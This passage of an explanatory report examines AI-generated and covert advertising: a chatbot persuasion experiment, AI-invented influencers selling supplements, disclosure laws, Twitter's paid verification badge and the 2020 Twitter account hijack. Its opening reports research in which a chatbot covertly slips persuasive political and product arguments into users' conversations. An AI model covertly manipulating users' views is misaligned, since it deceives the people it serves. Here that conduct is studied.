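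| When researchers measured it | During the conversation | From the discussion that followed | After eight weeks |

A product choice is generally easier to influence than a political view. Someone looking for a novel may be happy with any of a dozen, and the chatbot only has to get them to pick a particular one. To change a person's mind about basic income, it has to move them away from a view they already hold. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because most Americans don't have firm views on it, and they expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues.

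But the subject can't be the whole explanation, because one open conversation about basic income shifted answers by 21 points, roughly as much as concealed persuasion shifted book choices. The amount of persuasion probably mattered a great deal. When basic income came up in a covert conversation, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

Rare exposure explains part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives an estimate for those who received an argument because of the experiment:

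**0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations**

The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068. This is twice the average effect but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert effect may also have faded, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but the covert arguments could be weeks old. The effect was larger, 0.099, among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the final 24 hours. This group was not random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

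An influencer's post falls somewhere between these cases. Like the covert political arguments, it usually reaches people who haven't asked about the subject, and it can't answer their doubts. But the whole post can be about the product, and it can include a link to buy it. Followers may also see the influencer promote the product repeatedly. The political experiment found no sign that persuasion built up over time, but it was a weak test of repetition because basic income came up in only two or three conversations per person, on average, in the covert group.

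Advertising can also be profitable even when it influences very few people. In the earlier example, only 0.1% of the well-known influencer's viewers bought anything. An experiment with a few thousand people could easily miss a change of that size, so a small average effect doesn't show that covert advertising fails to sell.

### Posts by influencers

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people notice the hidden payment behind sponsored posts that a language model wrote for an influencer. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest substitute. For that study, two models rewrote six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020, following four different instructions. Each of 214 participants saw one original and three rewritten posts, all on different subjects and without labels. They rated how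 trustworthy the posts were and afterwards said whether they thought AI had been involved.

The rewritten posts scored almost the same for trustworthiness as the originals, with a difference of 0.016 on a five-point scale. Participants judged 49.1% of the posts correctly, were wrong about 37.7% and answered "don't know" for the rest. Joos and colleagues conclude that readers could not reliably detect the rewriting, though participants judged that AI was involved in 43% of the rewritten posts, compared with about 22% of the originals. Telling a model not to sound like AI didn't make its posts harder to detect. Participants identified 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% of the ones rewritten with the simplest instruction.

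When the models were told to add an idea that was not in the author's original, readers rated the posts as more trustworthy than those from the simplest instruction. An invented experience with a product might also make an influencer's post seem more trustworthy, but the experiment didn't test this. Its posts had no named author and no hidden payment, and people had written the first drafts. Recognising generated text also differs from recognising an advertisement, because a follower could correctly guess that AI polished a caption without realising that a brand paid for it.

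Other researchers have studied virtual influencers, whose faces are artificial, but they varied the character or the disclosure, not who wrote the text. In *Novelty vs. trust in virtual influencers*, human-like characters made people more willing to buy than anime-like ones did, but only when the sponsorship was undisclosed. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports that disclosing that an influencer was AI-generated reduced clicks on links in a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. Disclosure may therefore have more effect on a post than it had in the book experiment, perhaps because people can scroll past a post when they lose interest.

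## Invented endorsers and accounts with no following

A seller who wants a moving first-person story about a product can pay an influencer or impersonate one. In 2026 a number of brands instead generated a customer, with a face, a voice and a story about how the product had helped. These campaigns are a good test of the claim that a post needs a trusted account and an audience, because the endorser starts with no reputation and the account may have no followers.

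### Generated customers

On 21 June 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into brands that pass off AI-generated people as real customers. *Brands Secretly Deploy AI Influencers to Mimic Authentic Reviews* summarises its findings about three companies:

- Once, an app for event photographs, featured Instagram videos of a crying bride who praised the product for her wedding. A security firm analysed the footage and concluded that the bride was very probably AI-generated.
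- Maket, an app for designing homes, used an avatar who said she "could kiss the interior designer who showed me this". Maket confirmed that it used AI influencers, but said it did so on a small scale to test creative ideas.
- Ashle, a fashion brand based in Dubai, deleted images of a model with an extra finger after receiving questions about her. It said it had removed them because it had discontinued the designs.

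Maket's admission is the strongest evidence of the three, since detection software makes mistakes and an extra finger could come from careless retouching of a real photograph.

Brands make the people who produce this content sign non-disclosure agreements, so it is hard to tell how common the practice is. Clarissa Mansbridge, who has a commercial interest because she creates AI avatars, estimates that 40% to 60% of major brands' content now comes from AI. Donatas Smailys, who also has a commercial interest because he runs a marketing platform for human creators, says that artificial influencers don't deliver lasting value.

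PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026) reports that when the consumer group Which? showed people a set of real and fake videos, 70% could not identify all of them correctly. One mistake was enough to fail, so this figure doesn't show that most people are bad at spotting fakes. If there were ten videos, for example, people who judged each one correctly 90% of the time would still make at least one mistake in 65% of tests.

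Some of the clearest cases involve dietary supplements. Melanskia, an invented Amish woman with more than 300,000 Instagram followers, recommends a drink mix called Modern Antidote, which sells for just under $50 a jar. In March 2026 her account did not disclose that she was invented, according to The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. The brand's owner, Josemaria Silvestrini, relies on more than three dozen independent creators, who promote the product through what look like personal accounts. He claims that the product acts on microplastics in the body and plans to test this in a clinical study once he can afford one.

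Another supplement brand, Rosabella, used many AI avatars on TikTok to sell moringa, a plant powder. In February 2026, US health authorities issued recall notices for the brand's capsules after an outbreak of drug-resistant Salmonella linked to them put several people in hospital. The case shows that an ordinary-looking product can injure its buyers, although the contamination had nothing to do with AI.

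In July the New York Times found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans, according to MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026).

### The face and the script

*Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes the usual process for creating an invented endorser. The operator writes a character brief with a name, age, city and backstory. Image and video models produce the same face across hundreds of posts, and separate software produces the voice. A language model may write the captions and the replies to private messages.

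Most of an ad's persuasion can come from its text. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a TikTok account called WellWithHer, which promotes an app that reminds people to take weight-loss injections. One post opens with a picture of a woman crying in bed, which Harrison Dupré calls obviously AI-generated. The next image shows a text message from the woman's sister, who says she has found the injection pens and is proud of her. Beneath the message is a reminder from the app. Another post has the same structure, but with a woman crying at work and a message from her daughter, who wants her to be in the family photographs.

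The pictures show only that somebody is upset, and the messages give the reason to care about the product. It is unclear whether a person or a language model wrote the messages, but a model can easily produce new posts by changing the sister to a daughter, a husband or a colleague.

For *AI虚拟人代言产品“亲测有效”，是否站得住脚？* (2026), reporters at the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily tried several commercial programs for making avatar videos and found that they could also write the sales script. Some cost 28 yuan (about $4) a week and were advertised as able to make sales videos in bulk. The reporters also found avatars on social media praising the taste of noodles and the comfort of contact lenses.

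Writing for an invented persona is also easier than imitating a real influencer. Melanskia has no real voice to match, so her scripts can't fail the style tests that most models failed in the authorship experiments. They only have to suit the character and avoid contradicting her earlier posts. Scripts can still seem wrong for the character, as when an Instagram user remarked that they thought the Amish weren't allowed to use electricity.

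### No real person to protect

Most defences against impersonation depend on the impersonated person being real. A platform can compare a suspicious account with the genuine one, and the victim or their followers can report it. Many US states also require consent before anyone uses a person's likeness commercially. None of this helps when the endorser is invented, because there is no genuine account to compare and no real person whose consent is needed.

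Identity verification would have a limited effect too. If Instagram asked for documents, Silvestrini could show his own, and the platform would know who was responsible for the account. Viewers would still see an Amish woman unless the platform also made him display his name. He couldn't honestly obtain a badge certifying that Melanskia was a real person, but viewers would learn very little from a missing badge, as with most influencers. Verification would mainly help regulators and injured customers trace owners who are less open than Silvestrini.

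### Finding an audience from nothing

Melanskia's followers are evidence against the claim that audiences are hard to obtain, as are the 125,000 who follow an AI-generated Buddhist monk selling fibre supplements. The operators built both audiences around invented people. However, journalists write about the accounts that succeed, and Modern Antidote's creators may have started many others that nobody watched. Follower counts also don't show how many people bought anything.

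An account may not need followers, because recommendation feeds, according to the ASA's research, also show people posts from creators they don't know. A feed typically shows a new post to some users, measures whether they watch or share it, and shows it to more people if they do.

The best example is a campaign that relied mostly on real people. Indicator describes thousands of videos on TikTok and, to a lesser extent, Instagram in which young people, mostly female students, praise AI study apps without disclosing that they are paid. It identified dozens of accounts promoting one of these apps, Jenni. One account, created in August, had already posted more than 100 variations of the same advice. More than a third of the profiles did not mention Jenni, and none of the videos Indicator reviewed disclosed the payment.

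The campaign recruited creators by promising cash bonuses for videos that went viral. This makes sense for a seller who expects a few videos from unknown accounts to succeed but can't predict which. The creators bear much of the risk, because a video that nobody watches earns no bonus.

The company behind Jenni also ran accounts that posted staged arguments between students and teachers, played by actors and employees. One account received over 8 million views across more than 150 posts, or roughly 53,000 per post. That is about a thousand times the 50 views assumed earlier for a post from an obscure account. Indicator also reports 6 million likes for the account, or about three for every four views, which is implausibly high, so one of the figures may be wrong. A few very popular posts may also account for most of the views.

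A simple calculation shows why sellers make so many attempts. If each post has a probability *q* of spreading widely, and the posts succeed or fail independently, then

**chance that at least one of *n* posts spreads = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ**

Suppose that one post in a thousand spreads widely. An account that publishes 100 posts then has a 9.5% chance of at least one spreading widely, and 36 such accounts together have a 97% chance. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that posts are independent. Real posts are not, since a platform may suppress a whole campaign at once.

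Trying out generated endorsers is cheaper than trying out students. Timothy Caulfield, a health law researcher at the University of Alberta, points out that brands can test a huge variety of avatars until one works. They can also keep the successful character without renegotiating its fee. But the Jenni campaign produced a flood of hidden advertising using real people, so such schemes don't need generated ones. Students also have the advantage of being able to use the app.

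Platforms have tried to make AI-generated people easier to identify. Rijo reports that, as of October 2026, Instagram asks operators to mark the whole profile as AI-generated, TikTok requires a label on realistic generated posts, and YouTube has a similar setting for altered content. All three measures rely on the operator's cooperation. TikTok also labels some posts itself, but it tagged only some of Rosabella's avatars as AI-generated. Those it left unmarked included a series of Spanish-speaking naturopaths and nutritionists with different faces and the same voice.

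### Requiring proof of a human

If invented people can attract an audience so easily, platforms could require every account holder to prove that they are human. The simplest method is to check an identity document. In a more private design, a trusted organisation, instead of the platform, confirms that someone is a real person who has not registered before and gives them a digital credential. The person then uses cryptography to prove to a platform that they hold a valid credential, without revealing their name or which credential it is.

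Limiting each person to one credential could do more to curb mass advertising than requiring proof that account holders are human. If a platform also allowed only one account per credential, a single operator could not open a thousand accounts.

The privacy risks depend on the design. To prevent someone from registering twice, the issuer has to recognise them, usually from official documents or a body measurement such as an iris scan. People can't replace their irises after a data breach. A badly designed system could let the issuer and the platform combine their records and identify anonymous users, including people who post about an illness or an abusive partner. People without documents, or who are afraid to show them, could lose access altogether. Fraudsters might pay people for the use of their credentials.

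Even a perfect verification system would not stop most of these campaigns, because real people run them. Modern Antidote's creators could each prove that they are human and then post a video of an Amish woman. A student could also pass the check and then read out a script written by a language model. Reddit's new checks on suspicious accounts have the same limitation. If each creator were limited to one account, Silvestrini would still have more than three dozen accounts, one per creator.

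### What an avatar may claim

The US advertising industry founded the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 to regulate itself. In August 2026 NAD's vice president told MediaPost that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product". NAD attorney Laura Protzmann had written in June, in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (2026), that a generated performer can't claim to be human or to speak from experience, even with an "AI-generated" label. The crying bride would therefore be misleading even if she were labeled. NAD relies on voluntary compliance, so its position matters most to companies that care about their standing in the industry.

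In the US, the FTC's Endorsement Guides, revised in July 2023, explain how the agency applies the general ban on deceptive advertising. They define an endorser as someone who "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution", and the FTC has said that this includes endorsers who do not exist. An advertiser must therefore disclose its connection to an invented influencer as it would for a real one. Vittone (2025), in *Advertising and Marketing 2025*, adds that advertisers should disclose that the persona is AI-generated where this would matter to consumers.

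The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials is stricter. It prohibits fabricated testimonials outright and allows civil penalties. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises clients that labelling an AI-generated customer does not make the endorsement lawful, because the endorsement itself is the violation.

### Labels for generated performers

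New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), in force since 9 June 2026, requires sellers who produce an advertisement to disclose conspicuously that it contains a "synthetic performer", if they actually know that it does. The term covers a digital creation that is intended to look like a human performance and that viewers can't recognise as any identifiable person. The law therefore covers invented endorsers, to whom protection against impersonation doesn't apply.

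The law does not cover audio advertisements or AI used only to translate a human performer's words. Advertisements for films, games and similar works are also exempt if they use the performer in the same way as the work itself. Media that carry advertisements, such as broadcasters and publishers, are exempt too, so the law doesn't require them to check what sellers submit.

The law also doesn't require anyone to label generated text, as Croke Fairchild note in their discussion of AI-drafted headlines. Its effect therefore depends on the face, while the FTC's depends on whether the claimed experience is real. For advertisements shown in New York, the rules work roughly as follows:

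| Advertisement | New York label | FTC rules |
|---|---|---|
| A paid student truthfully recommends an app, using a generated script | Not required | Lawful if the student discloses the payment |
| A paid student describes an experience that a language model invented | Not required | Unlawful, even if the student discloses the payment |
| A generated model wears a dress and makes no claim to have bought it | Required | Lawful if the advertisement is otherwise truthful |
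| A generated bride says that an app helped at her wedding | Required | Unlawful, even with a label |

The penalty in New York is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but it is unclear what counts as one violation. A seller who publishes 100 unlabelled videos would owe $496,000 if each video counts separately, but only $1,000 if the whole campaign counts once. Modern Antidote charges about $1,000 for 20 jars.

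It is also unclear how the law treats brands that leave production to independent creators. Croke Fairchild thinks the brand bears primary responsibility, but the law's wording covers sellers who "produce" or "create" an advertisement. Silvestrini said in March that he was working with lawyers to comply.

The advertising industry opposed the law. Huamani (2026) reports in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* that the American Association of Advertising Agencies argued it would create uncertainty about compliance and discourage creative work. The objection about uncertainty has some force, since the law doesn't define "conspicuously" or specify whether a generated hand modelling a watch counts as a performer. A court might also find that the law unconstitutionally compels speech. At the end of August, Croke Fairchild knew of no major lawsuit against the law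 and no guidance from the state's attorney general, whom they expect to enforce it.

On 16 September, California's governor signed a bill requiring similar disclosures (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers*, 2026). The industry objected there too, arguing that the law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech" (MediaPost, *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads*, 2026).

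### Europe and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses AI professionally to create a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appears authentic. A cloned celebrity fits this definition more clearly than an invented woman does, although a video of her in a real shop might qualify because of the shop. Companies must also ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, including when a persona chats with followers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

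Article 50 separately requires labels on generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An ordinary caption about a face cream would probably fall outside this duty. Britain had no rule specifically requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated content when the Guardian published its investigation, as PYMNTS notes, but the general law against misleading advertising still applied.

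In September 2026 China's market regulator publicised a Beijing case in which a seller had used an AI avatar in a livestream to claim that an ordinary food improved immunity. The authorities treated this as false advertising under existing competition law and did not accept the avatar as an excuse. An avatar also can't meet China's legal requirements for endorsers. Zhu Wei, a law professor quoted by Workers' Daily, points out that endorsers must have used the product themselves or, in some cases, have a close relative who has.

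The Beijing authorities could act on the health claim without first establishing who or what had written it. The same approach would work against a false claim in a generated caption under a real person's photograph, which New York's labelling law does not cover. It would not help viewers who see a truthful but paid recommendation from a student, because that post fails only to disclose the payment. Indicator's lawyer, Robert Freund, said that the Jenni campaign probably broke the FTC's endorsement rules as well as TikTok's and Instagram's policies, yet the videos had been spreading for months.

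## Twitter's change from checked to paid verification

Identity checks do little about invented endorsers, because no real person is being impersonated. They should matter more when an account claims to belong to a real person or company. Twitter accidentally tested this in November 2022, when it stopped checking identity before granting its blue badge and began selling the badge instead, with almost no change to how it looked. This created a natural experiment, in which researchers can compare the periods before and after a change they did not arrange. The comparison is imperfect because Elon Musk had just bought Twitter and was changing other things at the same time.

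### What the badge required before and after

Twitter introduced its verification badge in June 2009 because impostors were posing as celebrities. An account had to be active, notable and authentic, and its owner had to show authenticity with proof of identity, such as a photo of a driving licence. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the badge meant that Twitter had confirmed that the real person or organisation knew of the account and approved it, even if an assistant wrote the tweets.

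On 9 November 2022 Twitter began giving the badge to anyone who paid $7.99 a month. Accounts with badges were soon impersonating Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the games company Valve, among others. Twitter suspended sales after two days. When it resumed them on 12 December, subscribers also needed a confirmed phone number, an account at least 90 days old (later 30) and a profile they had not recently changed. They still didn't have to be notable or prove who they were.

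People with the old badge kept it until April 2023, so for several months the same icon could mean either that Twitter had checked an account or that its owner had paid. In January 2023 Xiao and colleagues looked up the status of 2.85 million accounts that had posted in English the previous October. About 23,300 had bought a blue badge without having had the old one, slightly more than the roughly 20,200 that still had a badge from the old system.

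The new rules also required an account to be "non-deceptive" instead of authentic. The Commission interprets this as allowing anonymous and fictional accounts, and gives the example of a subscriber who uses the name Donald Duck. An invented persona like Melanskia, the Amish woman who sells a drink mix, could not have passed the old check but might pass the new one.

### Free insulin

On 10 November 2022, an account called @EliLillyandCo, with a newly bought badge, tweeted that insulin was free. Eli Lilly is one of the world's largest insulin makers, and some patients and healthcare providers reacted with both hope and confusion. The tweet spread quickly, and Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account. A writer later admitted running it to draw attention to the price of insulin. He or she said the account's biography had described it as a parody, but someone scrolling through a feed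 would have seen the name and badge without the biography.

Eli Lilly lost billions of dollars in market value on unusually heavy trading before the account came down. Investors who believed the tweet would have had an obvious reason to sell, but Xiao and colleagues warn that it is hard to establish the causal relationship between the tweet, the company's shares and movements in the wider healthcare sector.

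The case supports part of the reassurance about generated text. Anyone could have written the tweet, and a language model would have added nothing to it. It worked because of the company's name and a badge that people associated with identity checks. Under the old rules, the impostor could have posted the same words but would have struggled to get the badge. But the reassurance also depends on platforms continuing to check identities, and Twitter dropped its check within two weeks of its sale.

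Despite the conditions added in December, a Washington Post journalist obtained a badge for an account posing as Senator Ed Markey, who had agreed to the test.

### What people thought the badge meant

Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 Americans in January 2023, about two months after the change. Respondents chose from nine possible requirements for verification in general and on particular platforms:

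| | Platform confirms identity | Account pays a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Verification in general | 87% | 8% |
| Facebook | 75% | 9% |
| TikTok | 65% | 11% |
| Twitter's blue badge | 52% | 57% |

Most respondents had heard about the subscription, but about half still thought that Twitter confirmed identity. At least 25 must have chosen both answers, because the two groups add up to more than the total of 299 respondents. Thinking that Twitter confirmed identity was a reasonable mistake, since a platform could charge for a badge and also check identity.

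The researchers summarise the result for Twitter as "more than half", but the sample is so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 57%. The drop from 87% to 52% suggests that many people had already noticed that Twitter's badge meant less than before.

Few respondents understood the other two badges Twitter had introduced, gold for businesses and grey for governments. For the gold badge, 80% didn't know what it meant and 9% gave the right answer. For the grey badge, 87% didn't know and 5% were right. When the researchers described the requirements for the blue badge without naming Twitter, 56% thought them insufficient and 33% thought them sufficient.

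Of the survey's 299 respondents, 263 failed an attention check that told them to ignore the prompt and select a particular answer. The researchers concluded that the question was confusing, because people who failed it had given sensible written answers elsewhere. They also found that failing it had little relation to beliefs about Twitter's badge. Their explanation is plausible, but if the question was confusing, it can't serve as evidence that respondents were careful.

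The evidence that older people and those with weaker digital skills were more likely to misunderstand the badge is also weak. Neither relationship was statistically significant, and the one with age disappeared when the researchers accounted for digital skills. Of four groups ranked by self-reported digital skill, 65% of the second-lowest misunderstood the badge, compared with 46% to 48% of each of the others.

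### Who bought badges

Xiao and colleagues read the recent tweets of 157 accounts with paid badges, 173 with old badges and 149 chosen at random. Accounts that promoted a particular cryptocurrency or digital collectible were significantly more common among the buyers than in either of the other groups, as were accounts with favourable views of Musk. The buyers also leaned more conservative than holders of the old badge. These findings rest on the 479 accounts that the researchers read, not the full dataset of 2.85 million.

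The researchers suggest that cryptocurrency promoters bought badges to make their projects look legitimate. Promoters may also have wanted reach. From December 2022, Twitter promised subscribers priority in search results, mentions and replies, which would appeal to promoters even if every reader knew the badge was for sale. The data can't separate the two motives, and promoting a cryptocurrency isn't necessarily fraud.

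The same accounts show that badges appealed to people with something to sell:

| Type of account | Paid badge | Old badge | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 58% | 58% | 78% |
| Influencer | 19% | 25% | 7% |
| Business | 17% | 19% | 5% |
| Journalist | 0.6% | 36% | 0% |

Influencers were almost three times as common among the buyers as in the random sample, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. (An account could belong to more than one category.) Many were small creators who could never have met the old notability requirement. Selling badges helps an honest influencer with 8,000 followers, who can now get one, but a badge that anyone can buy doesn't help followers distinguish that influencer from an impostor.

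### Why badges can matter without making posts more believable

Xiao and colleagues describe two experiments from 2019, when Twitter still checked identity, on whether a badge makes readers believe a post. Vaidya and colleagues found in two surveys, reported in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, that people did not treat the badge as a sign of credibility or say they were more likely to share a tweet that had one. Edgerly and Vraga found that a badge made no significant difference to how credible people considered a news-related tweet or its source.

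These results are compatible with the Eli Lilly case because readers can know who wrote something without believing it. When Xiao and colleagues asked people what a badge meant to them, 61% of the answers mentioned confirmed identity and only 7% mentioned trustworthy or factual content. A badge can make readers more confident that an account belongs to Eli Lilly, but whether they believe the tweet depends on what they already think of the company.

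If *g* is the probability a reader assigns to an account being genuine, then

**belief in the post = *g* × belief if genuine + (1 − *g*) × belief if fake**

Suppose that a badge raises *g* from 30% to 90%. With invented figures for a famous company and an unknown vitamin seller, this gives:

| | Famous company | Unknown seller |
|---|---|---|
| Belief if genuine | 95% | 40% |
| Belief if fake | 5% | 35% |
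| Belief without a badge | 32% | 36.5% |
| Belief with a badge | 86% | 39.5% |

The badge greatly raises belief in the company's post because readers trust the real company and distrust an impostor. It does little for the vitamin seller because readers have no particular reason to trust someone for using their own name. It would also do little for a famous account that nobody suspected of being fake. If *g* rose only from 90% to 95%, belief in the company's post would rise by less than five points. An experiment on readers who have no reason to suspect an impostor could therefore find almost no effect, even if badges are very useful to someone posing as a famous company or influencer.

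### The European Commission's case against X

Twitter became X in July 2023. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of the fine to the verification badge. The rest was for failings in X's public library of advertisements and in researchers' access to data.

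The Act prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that deceive users or impair their ability to make informed decisions. The Commission argued that X had kept a familiar sign of an identity check after removing the check. Clicking on a subscriber's badge displayed the words "This account is verified". Subscribers who passed an optional identity check, which X began introducing in September 2023, had the same icon and the words "ID verified". Users had to click three times from the feed to find an explanation of what the badge meant.

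X said that people reviewed every application to some degree. The Commission calculated from X's figures that each review took at most 53 seconds on average if the reviewers worked 40 hours a week, or 79 seconds if they worked 60. This assumes that they did nothing else, so the real average may have been lower. A minute may be enough to spot an account impersonating a celebrity such as LeBron James, but it is not enough to establish who is behind an account.

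The Commission also objected that X ranked subscribers' replies to other people's posts higher without telling readers that this visibility was paid for. In 2023 France's campaign finance regulator had barred candidates from using the boost, which it considered a form of undisclosed advertising, in the six months before an election. A seller with no following can also pay for the boost and reply to popular posts, and so buy some of the reach that was supposed to be hard to obtain.

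X replied that the change had received wide publicity, that its help pages explained it, and that it was meant to reduce fake accounts. It also criticized the survey by Xiao and colleagues as a small American study by three students and their supervisor that had not been peer reviewed. The last point was out of date, because a peer-reviewed security conference had accepted the paper in 2023. The objection to the sample is fairer, because Americans' beliefs two months after the change are weak evidence of what Europeans believed in 2025, by which time more people may have learned that the badge was for sale.

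Even without the survey, the Commission considered it obvious that calling unverified accounts "verified" was deceptive. It noted that press coverage, mostly in English, could not have informed all of X's more than 100 million EU users. X had acknowledged in its own risk assessment that some users might wrongly think it had verified subscribers' identities, but said it had never tested how people understood the badge.

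X also cited the 2019 experiment by Vaidya and colleagues. The Commission dismissed it as irrelevant because it was about the credibility of posts, while the case was about the identity of accounts. The Commission was right to draw this distinction, which also reconciles the experiment with the Eli Lilly case.

### What changed in 2026

BetaNews' *Elon Musk tries to avoid EU wrath* (2025) reports that X had already begun showing users a prominent disclaimer about the badge by June 2025. The Commission did not think the changes X made that summer were enough. It told the company to stop calling users verified without reliable verification, explain the badge more clearly, end misleading boosts for accounts with it, and publicise the changes.

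The Commission did not publish its reasoning. The Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives made the decision public at the end of January 2026 (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). X appealed in February and submitted proposals for the badge in March. The US government has since announced that it will support X's attempt to overturn the fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

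In July the Commission accepted a plan from X and gave the company six months to carry it out, subject to an independent audit (BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026)). The measures described there mainly concern researchers' access to data, including advertisements. X had already changed the badge's label from "verified" to "Premium" for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). X says "It's business as usual" on the help page that explains the new label.

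The new label is more accurate, but the badge looks the same. Two weeks after the Commission accepted the plan, staff at BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, wrote that people still regularly call these accounts verified. They also said that nearly all the accounts promoting easy money from cryptocurrency in a typical feed have the badge, and that X's algorithm seems to boost them. They gave no counts, so this is only an impression.

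BEUC's staff add that subscriptions start at $3 a month. The cheapest tier probably doesn't include a badge, because X's help page lists badges only for the two more expensive tiers. But it still gives a subscriber's replies some priority, so a seller can buy a little extra reach without a badge.

### What other platforms require

Selling badges doesn't have to mean abandoning identity checks. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also began selling badges in 2023, and it dropped its requirement that accounts be notable. But it kept an identity check. The most recent rules that the Commission, X and Xiao and colleagues describe are as follows:

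| Platform | Main requirements for a badge | Date of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| X | Subscription, confirmed phone number, recent activity, no signs of deception; proof of identity optional | 2026 |
| Instagram | Subscription and government photo ID | June 2024 |
| TikTok | An active, authentic, complete, notable and secure account | January 2023 |
| YouTube | An authentic and complete channel with 100,000 subscribers | January 2023 |

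The rules for the last three may have changed since. "Authentic" doesn't necessarily mean that a platform asks for documents, although the Commission judged that other platforms' checks were generally more rigorous than X's.

Meta's version could help small influencers more than Twitter's old system did. The baker with 8,000 followers would have had little chance of counting as notable, but can now pay and show a passport to get a badge that would be harder for an impostor to get. But charging for protection leaves out influencers who don't expect to be impersonated until it happens.

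Influencers have generally not needed a badge to post or accept sponsorship, and most of the Instagram influencers that Zarei and colleagues studied had none. Brands can pay influencers directly, so a platform may not know about the deal. X requires creators to subscribe to Premium, and therefore to go through the subscription's review, before they can apply for a share of its revenue, but this is separate from what brands pay them.

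### The case for checking identity

Identity checks still have some use, and the best evidence is what happened when Twitter stopped them. Impostors with badges appeared almost immediately, and the problem was serious enough that the company halted sales within two days. Twitter employees had warned of impersonation in a document written before the launch. The Commission also cites a later case in which a customer seeking a refund from a travel company contacted a fake account with a badge, whose operator tried to defraud them.

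The evidence does not establish a rate of impersonation. Xiao and colleagues did not count impostors before and after the change, and the Commission said that its finding was not about impersonation as such. The burst of impersonation in November 2022 included jokes and protests by people exploiting a new loophole, so it probably exaggerates how much the old check prevented in an ordinary week. The case also does not show how much impersonation falls when a platform introduces a check.

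The old system also had faults. When Twitter tried to open it to more people in May 2021, demand overwhelmed it and some fake accounts received badges. Careful checks are easier for a few hundred thousand public figures than for every influencer who promotes products. Xiao and colleagues recommend using official documents to rigorously check people such as notable public figures and officials, and giving subscribers a visibly different badge. Neither measure would help when someone hijacks an account that has already passed the check, as happened to several famous Twitter accounts in 2020.

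X's argument that charging for badges reduces fake accounts also has some merit. The Commission accepted that a reduction might be "reasonable and even desirable", although it would not make the word "verified" accurate. A former Twitter employee told the Commission that a fee deters some kinds of spam by making each account more expensive, but does not deter people for whom $8 is trivial.

Suppose that the 1,000 posts from obscure accounts in the earlier example each come from a separate account with a badge, and that they again lead to 50 purchases. The badges would cost $7,990 for one month. A seller of a useless $20 cream would take in $1,000 and lose money. Someone selling a fraudulent investment for $2,000 would take in $100,000, so the badges would cost 8% of the proceeds. An $8 fee would therefore stop the cream seller but not the investment fraudster, whose victims each lose 100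 times as much.

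## Hijacked, sold and repurposed accounts

An identity check establishes who controls an account at the time of the check. A thief or buyer who takes over later gets a credible account with most of its followers, and a stolen account also keeps its badge.

### The Twitter takeover of July 2020

On 15 July 2020, attackers deceived several Twitter employees over the phone and used their credentials to reach the company's internal support tools. They targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45 and opened the private messages of 36, according to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020). The accounts included those of Barack Obama, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. The US Department of Justice charged three people and alleged that the tweets promised to double any bitcoin readers sent, but that the attackers kept the money.

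The badges on the famous accounts were genuine, and the accounts belonged to the people they named. Stronger passwords would not have prevented the takeover, because the attackers reset the passwords from inside Twitter. They had also got past the company's own two-factor log-in, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

Twitter noticed the same day and revoked the attackers' access, regained control of the accounts and temporarily stopped many other accounts from tweeting or changing their passwords. The attackers had reused the same phrases, so their tweets were easy to find and delete. About three hours after the first tweets, Twitter believed it had returned all the accounts to their owners.

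By then the attackers had received 426 transfers totalling just over 12.86 bitcoin, according to the London High Court judgment in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Joseph James O'Connor & Ors* (Hill, 2025). Estimates of their value at the time range from about $110,000 to $121,000.

The attackers would have received more than three times as much money if cryptocurrency exchanges had not blocked payments to them. Coinbase alone stopped about 1,100 customers from sending 30.4 bitcoin, then worth about $278,000, according to The Block's *Coinbase says it prevented over 1,000 customers from sending $280,000*. Only 14 Coinbase customers sent money before the block, about $3,000 in total.

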